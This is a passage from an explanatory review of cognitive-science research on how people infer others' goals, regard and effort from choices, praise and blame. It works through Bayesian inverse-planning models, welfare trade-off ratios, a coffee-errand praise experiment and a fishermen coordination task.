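All these models assume that evaluators treat actors as roughly rational and can work out what a rational actor would have done. That becomes harder as the number of possible plans grows. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability*, describe a robot that must collect three parts to make a key for either an orange or a green door. The robot takes a path that seems to lead to the orange key. But it could have collected the orange parts by a shorter path, so a full inverse-planning model infers that its goal is the green door. Many people overlook the shorter path and infer that the goal is the orange door.

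In their experiment, 47 adults in Japan watched part of an agent's route as it gathered coloured shapes, then rated four products it might be trying to make. Across nine such tasks, the full model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.765. The model did worst when the agent still had more than one kind of part to collect and so could continue in many ways. The correlation across tasks between the number of kinds remaining and the model's fit was −0.714.

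Nakahashi and Yamada repaired the model by giving extra weight to plans that are easy to predict from the steps so far. In this experiment, those were plans that the agent could complete with little further effort. The repaired model reached 0.916, and its fit did not get worse as the number of remaining kinds grew. The full model fitted a few participants better, apparently because they did consider the alternatives. When the researchers adjusted the strength of the bias for each person, the average correlation with individual ratings was 0.738, compared with 0.513 for the full model. Some of that gain is automatic, because the researchers chose each person's setting using the same ratings that the model then predicted.

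The researchers designed the tasks so that the two models would disagree, which makes the full model look worse than it would in most everyday scenes. Also, no one in the experiment praised or blamed the agent. Still, the grid experiments give a similar reason for caution. In the 2023 study by Wu and colleagues, the planning model's correlation with judgements of intention was 0.97 for simple figures but 0.72 when the red figure could anticipate the blue one. In their 2026 paper, they gave the blue figure a separate goal for how it wanted to appear, and the correlation for sophisticated figures was 0.94. A poor fit in a complex scene can therefore also mean that the model of the actor is too simple, rather than that evaluators are taking shortcuts.

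When evaluators take shortcuts, an observer has to allow for them. Suppose George missed his group's meetings because he was in the library repairing the group's data, but Andrew never considered that possibility. Andrew concludes that George did not care, and blames him. A listener who assumes Andrew considered every possible explanation will take his blame as stronger evidence against George than it is.

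## Choices about money: estimating how much one person values another

In the trolley and grid experiments, participants mostly judged what an actor was trying to do. With money, researchers can also measure how strongly an actor cares about someone, because the cost to one person and the benefit to the other are in the same unit. They express the result as a welfare trade-off ratio, the weight a person puts on another's welfare relative to their own. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write it as λ:

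u = w(self) + λ · w(other)

Here w(self) is what the actor ends up with and w(other) is what the other person ends up with. The ratio works like the utility weight that determined whether Ben would carry Ann's shopping, and it can also be negative.

Suppose your partner in a game gives up $30 so that you get $50. If she always takes the option with the higher utility, 50λ is more than 30, so her ratio, λ, is above 0.6. If she then refuses to give up $45 for the same $50, her ratio is below 0.9. Each choice sets only one limit, so, as Qi and colleagues point out, someone who won't give you their coat may want you to freeze, or may value their own warmth slightly more than yours.

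### From limits to probabilities

These limits are strict only if your partner never slips. Under softmax choice, the probability that she gives up a cost c so that you get a benefit b is:

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(λb − c)))

Take three possible ratios with equal priors, and set β at 0.1 per dollar.

| Ratio | Probability that she gives up $30 | Probability that she refuses to give up $45 | Posterior after the gift | Posterior after both choices |
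|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

After the gift alone, the highest ratio is the most probable. After the refusal, the middle ratio becomes the most probable, but the other two still have a probability of 19 per cent each, because a mean partner is occasionally generous and a devoted one occasionally keeps the money. With β at 0.5, the middle ratio would have a probability of more than 99 per cent, nearly the same result as the strict limits give.

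Researchers who want an actor's exact ratio therefore need many such choices. Qi and colleagues calculate that it takes 49 choices to get within 0.1 of a ratio between −2 and 3. They use a slider instead, on which each further step helps the other person by the same amount but costs the actor more than the last. In one version, the actor gets 70 − 11.25x² and the other person gets 50 + 22.5x, where x is the position of the slider. At 0 they get 70 and 50, and at 1 they get 58.75 and 72.50. The actor's utility is highest where x equals their ratio, λ, so one response is enough to measure it. Outside the laboratory, we have to judge people by whatever choices they happen to face.

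### Ten partners, two choices each

Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, in *Rational inferences about social valuation* (2023), tested how well people can estimate how much one person values another from very little evidence. They recruited 100 Americans online and 100 students, and analysed the answers of 63 and 67 of them, respectively. Nearly all the exclusions were for failed attention or comprehension checks. Each participant judged ten partners, knowing that a computer had generated them but imagining each as a different acquaintance. The partners chose between a sum of hypothetical money for themselves and a sum for the participant. After seeing two of a partner's choices, the participant estimated how likely that partner was to give in five more. In each of these, the participant would get $30 if the partner gave up a sum between $1.50 and $39.

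Five partners gave both times and five took both times. The researchers matched the totals within each group. Each giver passed up $14 overall and let the participant have $125 ($123 in one case, because of an addition error), while each taker gained $60 and cost the participant $35. Anyone who only added up gains and losses would have treated all the givers the same way, and likewise all the takers. The table shows four of the partners.

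| Partner | Choices | Ratio the model inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives up $29 so that you get $29; lets you have $96, which also spares the partner a $15 loss | 1.53 |
| E | Gives up $5 so that you get $35; gives up $9 so that you get $90 | 1.04 |
| F | Takes $50 when you could have had $29; takes $10 when you could have had $6 | 0.36 |
| J | Takes $1 when you could have had $35; takes $59 when you would have got nothing anyway | −0.49 |

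The ratios come from a Bayesian ideal observer, a model that makes the best predictions given its assumptions about how people choose. Partner E's gifts show only that the ratio is probably above 0.14. The model's estimate is much higher because its prior allows for many larger ratios that fit the gifts equally well. The researchers estimated this prior, a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.01, from the students' predictions about partners whose choices the students had not seen.

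Noise in the ideal observer model also differs from softmax noise. Under softmax, multiplying both sums by ten makes a partner far more predictable, because the difference in utility also grows tenfold. In the ideal observer model, the partner slightly misjudges the ratio of the two sums, so predictability depends only on that ratio.

Across the 50 predictions, the model's answers correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.978 in the online group and 0.988 among the students. The median correlation for individuals in the online group was 0.86. Participants made less extreme predictions than the model, but they distinguished among givers and among takers, so they were not just adding up gains and losses.

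Participants may still have used a shortcut. In each pair, one choice was much more revealing than the other, and someone who looked only at the two sums in that choice would rank the partners in the same order as the model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people consider what a partner gave up and the benefit it brought than that they combine evidence according to Bayes' rule. A harder test would use partners who were sometimes generous and sometimes selfish.

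### Anger at being valued too little

After seeing a partner's two choices, participants rated how angry and how grateful they felt. They were angrier at the takers with lower inferred ratios, although every taker had cost them the same amount and gained the same amount. The result held in both groups.

Quillien and colleagues connect this with a theory that anger is a way to bargain for better treatment from people who value us too little. If a woman grabs your scarf to wipe tomato juice off her face, you will be angry. If she uses it as a tourniquet for her bleeding child, you may not be angry at all, although the scarf is just as stained. This kind of anger depends on what the actor's choice reveals about their values, so an observer can reason back from it. If Alice is furious with Bob for refusing a small favour, the favour would probably have been little trouble for him. If she is upset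 that he forgot her birthday, the two are probably close, for the same reason that closer friends in the stories about blame were blamed more for missing the party.

The results for gratitude were weaker. Gratitude depended mostly on whether the partner had given, and the inferred ratio had no reliable effect online and only a small one among the students. But more than half of the ratings for givers were at the top of the seven-point scale, so participants had little room to report more gratitude to some givers than to others. Experiments with smaller gifts might show whether gratitude reveals as much about a giver as anger does about a taker.

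### When a larger gift counts against the giver

Participants in those studies knew what each partner could have done. In ordinary life, we often don't know how much a giver could afford. In *When giving more makes you look worse* (2026), Horner, Btesh and colleagues asked 129 people in Britain and the United States to rate how much imaginary givers cared about them. Each giver had drawn either $20 or $100 from a raffle machine and shared some of it with the participant. When participants could not see how much the giver had drawn, they gave lower ratings for a gift of $25 than for a gift of $20.

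If a giver had either $20 or $100, a gift of $25 means that the giver had $100 and kept three-quarters of it, while a gift of $20 might be everything the giver had. A Bayesian observer who doesn't know which amount the giver had estimates how much the giver values the recipient in each case, then averages the estimates, weighting each by the posterior probability of that case.

Suppose that giving everything suggests a ratio of 1.5, giving a quarter suggests 0.35 and giving a fifth suggests 0.25. If the observer thinks a giver of $20 is equally likely to have had $20 or $100, the estimate is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.88. A giver of $25 must have had $100, so the estimate is 0.35. People rarely give away all they have, so the observer may think the giver of $20 probably had $100. But the $20 gift still leads to a higher estimate than the $25 gift if the chance that the giver had only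 $20 is more than 8 per cent.

The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.96, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers fitted eleven quantities to the data and decided only after collecting it that each extra dollar should matter less than the last. The drop in ratings between $20 and $25 when the endowment was hidden is stronger evidence, because a rule that more money means more regard cannot explain it. When participants could see the endowment, their ratings rose steadily with the gift.

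Participants gave too little weight to how common rich givers were. The machine gave some of them a 20 per cent chance of meeting a rich giver and others an 80 per cent chance, but the fitted model suggests that they reasoned as if the chances were 41 and 61 per cent. Horner and colleagues also warn that the drop depends on there being only two possible endowments. Where wealth varies more smoothly, an extra $5 would reveal little about it. Still, if Alice praises someone for giving her $25, Bob needs some idea of the giver's wealth before he can infer from the gift how much they value her.

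### Leaving something for the next person

People can also show regard for others without giving them anything. A passenger who quietly leaves a seat free for someone else has less to gain in reputation than one who makes a show of offering it, perhaps to look kind. Psychologists call this kind of consideration social mindfulness. *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) models how people recognise it.

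In one scenario, Nina can take two treats from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, and Omar gets the rest. Nina prefers brownies. When she didn't know what Omar liked, participants thought her considerate for taking one of each and rather selfish for taking both brownies. When she knew that he preferred cupcakes, taking both brownies gave each of them their favourite, and participants inferred that she cared about his preferences as well as her own. If she took one of each instead, they inferred that she did not care about him.

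In the model, Nina weighs her own reward against the reward she expects Omar to get, given what she believes about his tastes. The first version could not explain why leaving Omar a choice seems considerate. If Nina knows nothing about his tastes, each treat has the same expected value r for him, so any two treats are worth 2r, whether or not they are the same kind. The researchers therefore assumed that a second treat of the same kind is worth less than the first. If it is worth half as much, two cupcakes have an expected value of 1.5r, while two different treats still have 2r, so leaving two different treats is better for Omar.

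The model's correlation with the average judgements of 40 participants was 0.89. In a second experiment, another 40 people inferred preferences from what two colleagues had bought at a bakery, and the correlation was 0.87. In that experiment, the correlation was 0.58 for a model based only on how much the first person sacrificed and 0.01 for one based only on how well the second person did. Neither of these simpler models accounts for what Nina was trying to do for Omar while also pleasing herself.

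In a further experiment that reversed the inference, participants knew how much the first person cared about the other and had to infer what the first person knew. For instance, a considerate colleague who takes the last scone probably believes that nobody else wants it. Similarly, if someone praises Nina as thoughtful for taking both brownies, a listener can guess that she knew Omar was fond of cupcakes.

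### More than one motive

A single ratio can't represent everything people want from a division of money. Suppose Carla could have 5 points and leave Dev 1, but chooses 4 points each. She gives up 1 so that he gains 3, which suggests a ratio above one third. Next she can choose 2 points each, or take 1 and leave Dev 5. The trade is the same, but she refuses it. An observer who uses only one ratio must treat one of these choices as noise. But if Carla dislikes being ahead of others and is otherwise indifferent to Dev's payoff, both choices make sense, because the equal split in the second case doesn't put her ahead.

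Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, propose a Utility Bayesian Model that allows for such motives. In a simplified form, its utility function is:

U = self-interest × own payoff + altruism × other's payoff − envy × amount behind − guilt × amount ahead

The observer uses Bayes' rule to update all these weights together, and the posterior after each choice becomes the prior for the next round. In the full version, the effect of large payoffs and large gaps can also be more or less than proportional to their size.

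In the first test, 83 people predicted the choices of four programmed characters. One wanted both players to do well, one cared only about its own payoff, one wanted to do well itself and the other player to do badly, and one wanted to lose. The researchers scored each model by how improbable it made the participants' predictions, so a lower score is better. Their model scored 5,811, against 10,684 for a version that did not learn and 13,272 for random guessing. The best of more than 15,000 models in which observers sort people into a few fixed types scored about 8,470. People apparently judge others on a continuous scale rather than sorting them into types. But this test used only the weights for self-interest and altruism, so it does not show that observers learn about someone's envy or guilt.

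In the second test, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices, with random payoffs from 1 to 5 points. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions and selected one with seven parameters. The evidence for this function is weaker than the long search suggests, because the comparison left out learning and a second function, when allowed, fitted 37 of the 73 students better. In simulations with known parameters, the researchers recovered altruism well, with a correlation of 0.86 between true and estimated values, but the correlation was only 0.39 for how sharply people respond to larger gains of their own.

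Among 30 students with positive weights on both payoffs, the researchers report that people valued their own payoff on average about nine times as much as the other person's. This is an average of ratios, so a few people with almost no altruism can raise it greatly. The students' own payoff received an average of 75.5 per cent of the combined weight, which is closer to three to one.

The most useful result here is that people expected others to mind being behind, when in fact others minded being ahead. The choices implied average weights of 0.26 on guilt and 0.02 on envy, while the predictions implied that people expected others to have weights of about −0.04 and 0.20. If this is right, observers may reason sensibly from a mistaken forward model. Someone who does not expect guilt would attribute Carla's first choice to altruism and then wrongly predict that she would give up another point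 to leave Dev with 5.

This finding comes from one group of students, who played for points and might meet the same person again. Some of their choices may therefore have been strategic, but the utility function has no term for strategy.

### How much and why

Adding envy and guilt gives a fuller account of how much someone values each outcome, but may still not explain why they value it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a philosophical paper on how AI systems could learn what people value, De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that simple utility functions leave out the connections between values. For example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. Such a function can record that she values both the vaccination and staying well, but not that she values the vaccination because it helps her stay well.

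On this account, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose staying free of flu is worth 40 units to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The vaccination is then worth 0.15 × 40, or 6 units. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, the vaccination's value falls to zero. To predict that she will lose interest, an observer needs to know why she valued the vaccination, not only that she valued it at 6 units. De Font-Reaulx adds that the same reasoning lets us predict people's attitudes to things they have never encountered. For example, we know a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom because we know people value their health.

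The same objection applies to the welfare trade-off ratio. The partner who gave up $30 so that you could have $50 may care about you, expect a favour in return or want to look generous. All three reasons are consistent with a ratio above 0.6. Qi and colleagues define the ratio as the overall result of such motives, including reputation and social norms. As long as the situation stays the same, an observer can predict the partner's choices without knowing the motive. But if nobody is watching, or you can no longer return the favour, the observer needs to know the motive to predict what the partner will do.

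This limits what the experiments can show more than it undermines their results. Quillien and colleagues asked for predictions about further choices in the same game, where one number per partner was enough. They acknowledge that people may not expect someone who was generous in public to be equally generous in private. Stanley and colleagues deliberately set aside reputation and reciprocity. Their extra terms would not help here, since someone can give up a lead because they dislike inequality or because they want to be seen giving it up.

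The objection also does not apply to every model that contains a utility function. In the trolley model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, Hank wants the trolley to hit the man on the loop only because this will save the five, and the model represents that connection explicitly. The model of Nina's choice has some of this structure, because leaving cupcakes is worth something to her only if she believes that Omar will enjoy them. De Font-Reaulx accepts inverse planning and wants to extend it with networks that link a person's values to each other through that person's beliefs.

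The paper does not test whether people reason about others in this way. An experiment could have participants watch a partner give money in public and then predict how much the partner would give in private. A model with a single fixed ratio would predict no change, but participants who suspect that the partner wanted to look generous should expect less.

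## The coffee errand: inferring from praise how far someone went for a colleague

In the experiments with money, participants saw what each partner chose and judged the partner by it. An observer who hears only that Matthew praised Nicholas must first work out what Nicholas did, then infer how much he cares. In their second experiment, Davis and colleagues made this problem measurable by asking how far someone went to bring a colleague a coffee.

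Participants looked at towns drawn as seven-by-seven grids of tiles. Each town had an employee's home, a coffee shop and an office, and arrows traced the employee's route from home to the shop and then to the office. Crossing a blue tile took 1 unit of effort, while crossing a red tile, where traffic was heavy, took 3. On one map, Nicholas fetches Matthew's coffee by crossing twenty blue tiles and one red one, which takes 23 units. Going straight to the office would have taken 13, so the favour took 10 extra units of effort.

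In every errand, the colleague gets one coffee, which they would not have had without the person who fetched it. The benefit and that person's causal role therefore stay constant, and only the effort varies.

### A lower bound on how much he cares

The model applies the naïve utility calculus to this choice. Let R be the value that Nicholas places on Matthew getting the coffee. Reaching the office is worth the same to him by either route, so it drops out of the comparison. Fetching the coffee then has a utility of R − 23, and going straight to work has a utility of −13. Nicholas prefers the errand only if:

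R − 23 > −13, so R > 10

In general, R must be greater than C(a) − C(a′), where a is the route Nicholas took and a′ is the one he would have taken anyway. This additional cost is only a lower bound on R, which could be 11 or 100. If the coffee is worth 20 units to Matthew, and Nicholas has no other reason to fetch it, Nicholas's welfare trade-off ratio towards Matthew is above 0.5.

The model uses this lower bound to predict praise, although the bound is not itself an estimate of R. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks that every value of R from 0 to 30 is equally likely. An additional cost of 10 rules out values below 10 and leaves an average of 20, while an additional cost of 22 leaves an average of 26. If the shop is on the way and the additional cost is zero, the average is still 15, because Nicholas might have been willing to go much further. So an evaluator has some reason to praise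 even a favour with no additional cost.

Davis and colleagues compared this model with two others. One uses the total cost, as if Nicholas would otherwise have stayed at home, and the other gives some weight to both costs.

### How people praised the errand

Fifty adults rated 48 maps on a slider from 0 (no praise) to 100 (a lot). The total cost ranged from 6 to 25 and the additional cost from 0 to 22. Longer routes tended to include longer detours, but the two costs correlated at only 0.60, so the researchers could separate their effects.

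Total cost predicted average praise with a correlation of 0.68, additional cost with 0.92, and both together with 0.93. In cross-validation, the model with both costs did better than the one with additional cost alone by more than three standard errors. But additional cost alone gave the best fit for 31 of the 50 participants, compared with 13 for both costs and 5 for total cost. The remaining participant's ratings did not follow either cost.

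Grouping the published ratings by additional cost shows how praise rose.

| Additional cost | Number of maps | Average praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 |
| 4 | 6 | 41 |
| 6 | 7 | 48 |
| 8 | 3 | 53 |
| 10 | 6 | 62 |
| 12 | 4 | 60 |
| 16 | 5 | 69 |
| 22 | 1 | 75 |

As expected, a favour that cost nothing extra still earned some praise. The fitted equation for the model with both costs was:

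praise = 25.44 + 0.61 × total cost + 2.09 × additional cost

For Nicholas, this gives 60, and participants' averages for the two maps with his costs were 60 and 61. Because the total cost includes the detour, each unit of detour adds 2.70 points, compared with 0.61 for each unit of the ordinary commute.

Three other errands each had a total cost of 18 and an additional cost of 12, so the models predict equal praise for them. Participants gave praise of 51 and 53 for two of them, but 70 for the third. Something else about the routes must have mattered, perhaps how far the employee had to double back.

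It is odd that the commute counts at all, because Nicholas would have made it without the coffee. *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that people judging collaborators considered both how much effort someone made and how much they could have made instead. People also tend to think that those who work harder at a task are more moral. A replication that Fillon (2025) recommended in *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?* found this in several countries. A long walk to work might earn Nicholas a little credit of this kind, even though it isn't evidence of his regard for Matthew.

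The philosophical article *Enhancement and desert* offers a different reason to praise unnecessary effort. If Kerr puts in more work than an achievement requires and Lester does not, we may think Kerr deserves more praise because she would probably have worked harder had it been necessary. The extra work then matters only as evidence of what she was willing to do. This could justify praising an employee for taking a needlessly long route to find good coffee, but not for a long commute, which the employee makes for the sake of the job.

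### Sacrifice or benefit

Because each errand delivers one coffee, the experiment cannot show whether people praise the sacrifice or the good it does. Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, varied the two separately. Participants read about donors who gave, for instance, $20, $200 or $2,000, which cured either one child's blindness or ten children's. Johnson analysed ratings from 533 people on a scale from 0 to 10. Donating ten times as much raised praise by 0.40 points. Helping ten times as many people raised it by about 0.16, which was not statistically reliable. Johnson's earlier *Dimensions of Altruism* (2018) found much the same whether the donation helped people in the donor's own country or abroad.

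If people praise sacrifice because it reveals good character, sacrifice should affect their praise less once they know the donor's character. Johnson tested this on another 509 people, who read that the donor gave away about 30 per cent of a modest salary each year. The effect of a tenfold larger donation on praise fell to 0.25 points, and its effect on judgements of character was no longer reliable.

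Both results support the coffee model's assumption that evaluators judge what an actor values by how much the actor gave up, and base their praise on that judgment. They also mean that if Matthew already considers Nicholas a saint, his praise will depend less on the length of the detour, so an observer can infer less about the detour from it.

The same is true if Matthew regards the errand as a duty. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* connects praise with going beyond what others expect. In an office where people take turns to fetch coffee, Matthew may give Nicholas little praise even for a long detour. A newcomer who doesn't know about the arrangement could wrongly conclude that the shop was on Nicholas's way.

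### From praise back to the route

In the second part of the experiment, another 50 people reasoned in the opposite direction. They first gave low, medium or high praise to three employees, whose additional costs were 0, 6 and 25. Then they saw 36 pairs of maps. For each pair, they learned how much praise an employee had received for picking up the coffee (for example, Lisa had given David low praise) and moved a slider to show which of the two routes they thought the employee had taken.

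To apply Bayes' rule, the model needs the probability of each praise label for each route. Davis and colleagues rescaled the costs to run from 0 to 1 and placed low praise at 0, medium praise at 0.5 and high praise at 1. A label becomes less likely the further a route's cost is from the label's position:

likelihood of the label ∝ exp(−(x − m)² / (2σ²))

Here x is the rescaled cost, m is the position of the label, and σ is the spread. The researchers used the participants' answers to estimate σ as 0.4. Both routes start with a prior of 0.5.

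Suppose David received low praise, and one route has an additional cost of 0 and the other 4. Dividing by 22, the top of the scale, converts the 4 to 0.18. The relative likelihood of low praise is 1 for the route with no detour and about 0.90 for the other, so the posterior probability that David took the route with no detour is 1 / (1 + 0.90), or about 0.53. If the second route has an additional cost of 22 instead, its relative likelihood falls to 0.044 and the posterior for the route with no detour rises to 0.96.

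The table gives the probability that David made the detour when the other route has no additional cost.

| Additional cost of the detour | After low praise | After medium praise | After high praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Medium praise cannot distinguish no detour from the longest one, because both are equally far from the middle of the scale. High praise is quite strong evidence for even a small detour over none. It is unlikely in either case, but nearly three times as likely after the small detour.

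The most accurate version of the model used the average praise ratings from the first part of the experiment instead of a formula. The correlation between its predictions and observers' average answers, calculated from the published figures, was 0.87. This is good evidence that praise and inference are connected, because the ratings and the inferences came from different people.

### Detour or distance

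The observers also paid more attention to the total cost than the people who had given praise did. The correlation with the observers' average answers was 0.82 for the total-cost model, 0.78 for the additional-cost model, and 0.84 for the model with both.

The example of Lisa's low praise for David used a pair of routes of this kind. One route had a total cost of 15, but the coffee shop was on the way. The other had a total cost of 6, including 4 for a detour. In the first part of the experiment, the two errands earned almost the same praise, 30 and 29. The additional-cost model slightly favours the longer route, giving the shorter one a probability of 0.47, while the observers gave the shorter one 0.62.

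The clearest reversal involved two employees. The first lived almost next door to the office and travelled 9 units, 8 of them for the coffee. The second travelled 22 units but passed the shop on the way. People who judged these errands directly praised the first employee more, 59 compared with 47. But when observers learned that someone had received high praise, they gave the second employee's route a probability of 0.60. The additional-cost model gives it 0.13 and the total-cost model 0.90.

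The correlations from the two parts are not directly comparable because the pairs in this part differed from the single maps in the first. A fairer comparison is with the answers observers would have given to these 36 pairs if they had simply reversed the earlier praise ratings. Those answers would have had a correlation of 0.72 with the total-cost model and 0.92 with the additional-cost model, whereas the actual correlations were 0.82 and 0.78.

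The pair with the clearest reversal contributes a lot to this difference. Without it, the observers' correlations are about 0.85 for total cost and 0.84 for additional cost, whereas reversing the earlier ratings would give about 0.82 and 0.93. Observers still gave the detour too little weight, but the evidence that they preferred total cost nearly disappears. Davis and colleagues call the differences between the models relatively small.

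### Did the observers reverse anything?

Davis and colleagues suggest that the inference takes more mental effort. The arrows show the total cost directly, but to find the additional cost, a participant has to imagine a route that nobody took. Someone giving praise does this once per map, while an observer has to do it for two maps and then compare how well the praise fits each. Some observers may have just compared the lengths of the routes instead.

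One pair supports this explanation. Two employees followed identical routes, but one town had a much lower-cost route to the office, so the coffee there had an additional cost of 8. After low praise, observers should have favoured the other town, where the additional cost was zero, but they gave it only 0.54 on average. Some confidently chose it, some chose the town with the detour, and others were unsure. Many may have missed the lower-cost route, much as participants in Nakahashi and Yamada's experiment overlooked a shorter path to the coloured shapes.

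But the observers did give detours some weight. In another pair, both routes had a total cost of 12, but the detour had an additional cost of 10 and the other route had none. After high praise, observers gave the detour a probability of 0.78, although the total costs gave them no reason to prefer it. They do not seem to have hurried, either. They averaged 18 minutes for 36 pairs, or about 30 seconds per pair, whereas people in the first part took about 12 seconds per map. Both figures include the time spent on instructions.

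A common objection to models of this type is that they require too much mental effort. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, argue that reasoning backwards from an action is more plausible if people consider only a few relevant alternatives. The coffee task already meets this condition, because each map has just one important alternative, going straight to work. If people still skip that comparison, limiting the alternatives is not enough to make the full calculation realistic.

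More radically, the observers may have followed a rule such as "more praise, more walking" instead of working backward from the praise they would have given. People do seem to connect rewards with effort. *Judgments of effort exerted by others are influenced by received rewards* reports that what someone received affects how hard others think they worked. A slightly better rule, "more praise, bigger detour", would also explain the pair in which both routes cost 12.

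The experiment can hardly distinguish such a rule from Bayesian inference, because the model places low, medium and high praise at the bottom, middle and top of the cost scale. Someone who matches small with small and large with large will usually choose the same route as the model. Medium praise did little to separate them. A person with only a crude rule would not know what to do with it, and observers' average answers in the twelve pairs with medium praise stayed between 0.37 and 0.65. But the model with both costs was nearly as undecided, with predictions from 0.40 to 0.66.

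If observers used a shortcut that gave the same answers as the coffee model, that would not count against the model, because it does not describe mental steps, and neither does the one by Stanley and colleagues. But in some pairs the observers reached a different answer from the model's, which is still a difficulty for it.

The second group may also have worked backward from a different model of how people give praise. The first group said how much praise they thought an employee deserved. The second had to guess why a particular colleague gave praise, and may have assumed that Lisa would be impressed by a long journey or would not know how close David lived to the office. Either assumption would make it sensible to rely on total distance. Participants in Stanley and colleagues' study similarly expected others to care about different things from those that guided their own choices.

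A better test would change how the evaluator gives praise. Suppose participants learn that Lisa praises people for arriving early and ignores detours. Participants who reason backwards from her habits should infer little about David's route from her praise, while those who simply associate more praise with more walking would answer as before. The test would also be better if the same people gave praise and drew inferences. If those who overlook the detour as observers also overlook it when giving praise, they could be reasoning correctly from their own model of how people give praise.

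### When more effort earns less praise

So far, more effort has always meant more praise. Davis and colleagues point out that this may not hold when someone goes to extremes. If a colleague constantly does more than anyone could reasonably ask, people may suspect an ulterior motive. The recipient may also feel uncomfortable with so much attention, or worry about having to return the favour. And since praise encourages people to continue, a recipient who wants less of this attention has a reason to give less praise.

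The ratings show no decline, but they suggest that praise levels off. The first 10 units of additional cost raised average praise by about 31 points, and the next 12 raised it by about 13. Only one map had an additional cost of 22, so the shape of the curve at the top is uncertain. Johnson also cites earlier work in which very generous acts earned no more praise than slightly generous ones, although people gave more blame for greater harm.

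Suspicion can grow with effort. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one colleague in ten wants something in return. Kind colleagues would make a 4-unit detour 30 per cent of the time and a 22-unit detour only 2 per cent of the time. Colleagues who want something would make them 40 and 20 per cent of the time. After the short detour, the probability that Nicholas wants something is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.27), or about 0.13. After the long one, it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.018), or about 0.53. The lower bound on R is correct in both cases, and it is higher for the long detour. But R now measures how much Nicholas wants to deliver the coffee, which is no longer the same as how much he values Matthew.

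The loss of praise should depend on what people think Nicholas wants. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) reports four studies with 1,882 participants, who judged helping for the sake of a relationship to be less good than selfless helping but better than helping for selfish reasons, such as reputation. They more often thought a relationship motivated the helper if the helper revealed their identity only to the recipient, rather than to everyone or nobody. Nicholas may therefore seem to want a friend if he quietly leaves the coffee on Matthew's desk with a note, whereas Matthew may wonder whether he wants a promotion if he presents it at the morning meeting.

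Discomfort could enter the calculation as a separate cost. Chen and colleagues propose that what two people do together can cost them discomfort as well as physical effort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other or makes one depend on the other. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ determines how quickly discomfort falls as people become closer. With a risk of 8 and γ = 1, discomfort is 6 at an intimacy of 0.25 and 2 at an intimacy of 0.75. Their main examples are acts like biting from the same burrito, which is ordinary for a couple but awkward for colleagues. They did not apply the formula to praise, but if extravagant favours work similarly, a detour across town might delight a close friend and embarrass someone Nicholas met last week.

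Such a decline makes effort harder for an observer to infer, because very different amounts of effort could earn the same praise. Suppose Nicholas made a detour of 2, 10 or 22 units, each equally likely beforehand, and Matthew gives low praise with probability 0.6 for the shortest, 0.1 for the middle one and 0.4 for the longest, which he finds excessive. After low praise, the probabilities of the three detours are 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36. An observer who assumes that praise always rises with effort would almost rule out the longest detour, and might conclude that Nicholas made little effort even if he had taken it.

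## The fishermen: inferring from blame what went wrong in a group

Only Nicholas could have brought Matthew's coffee, so people judging the errand just had to consider his choice. In a group, the right choice for each member depends on what the others are likely to do. In their third experiment, Davis and colleagues tested whether observers can infer what went wrong from the blame that follows a group's failure.

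The setting is a village with three fishermen, each with his own lake. Fallen trees block the road, and nobody can sell fish until it is clear. Each fisherman has a strength of 1, 2 or 3, which is the number of sacks of fish he can catch or trees he can remove in a day. Either job takes all day. Everyone knows how many trees there are and how strong the others are, but they live too far apart to talk. In the evening they share the earnings equally, or get nothing if the road is still blocked.

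Suppose two trees block the road. Fishermen A and C have strength 2, and B has strength 3. Any one of them could clear the road alone. The village does best if A or C clears it, because the other two then sell five sacks, compared with four if B clears it. Instead, all three go fishing, catch seven sacks and sell none because the road is still blocked. They all did the same thing, but most people would blame A and C and not B. To predict this, the researchers first needed a model of what each fisherman should have done.

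### What each fisherman should do

They compared two models. In the simpler one, a fisherman lists the combinations of actions that give the best possible result and picks one of them at random. The example has two such combinations. A clears the road in one of them, so he should clear it with a probability of 50 per cent. B fishes in both, so he should fish with a probability of 100 per cent.

The other model uses level-k reasoning, in which k is the number of steps a person thinks ahead about what others will do. At level 0, a fisherman chooses at random. At level 1, he assumes that the others choose at random, works out how many sacks the village can expect to sell after each of his two actions, and uses a softmax rule to choose between the actions. At level 2, he assumes that the others reason at level 1, and so on.

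The two models can give different results. Suppose three trees block the road and the men's strengths are 3, 1 and 2. The village can sell three sacks if the strongest man clears the road and the others fish, or if he fishes and they clear it together. If he considers only the best result of each choice, he has no reason to prefer either. At level 1, however, he expects each of the others to fish half the time. If he clears the road, the village sells 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 sacks on average. If he fishes, the village sells his three sacks only when both of the others clear trees, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.75 and clearing is the safer choice. At the next level, the others expect him to clear the road and so are more inclined to fish, which gives him more reason to clear it.

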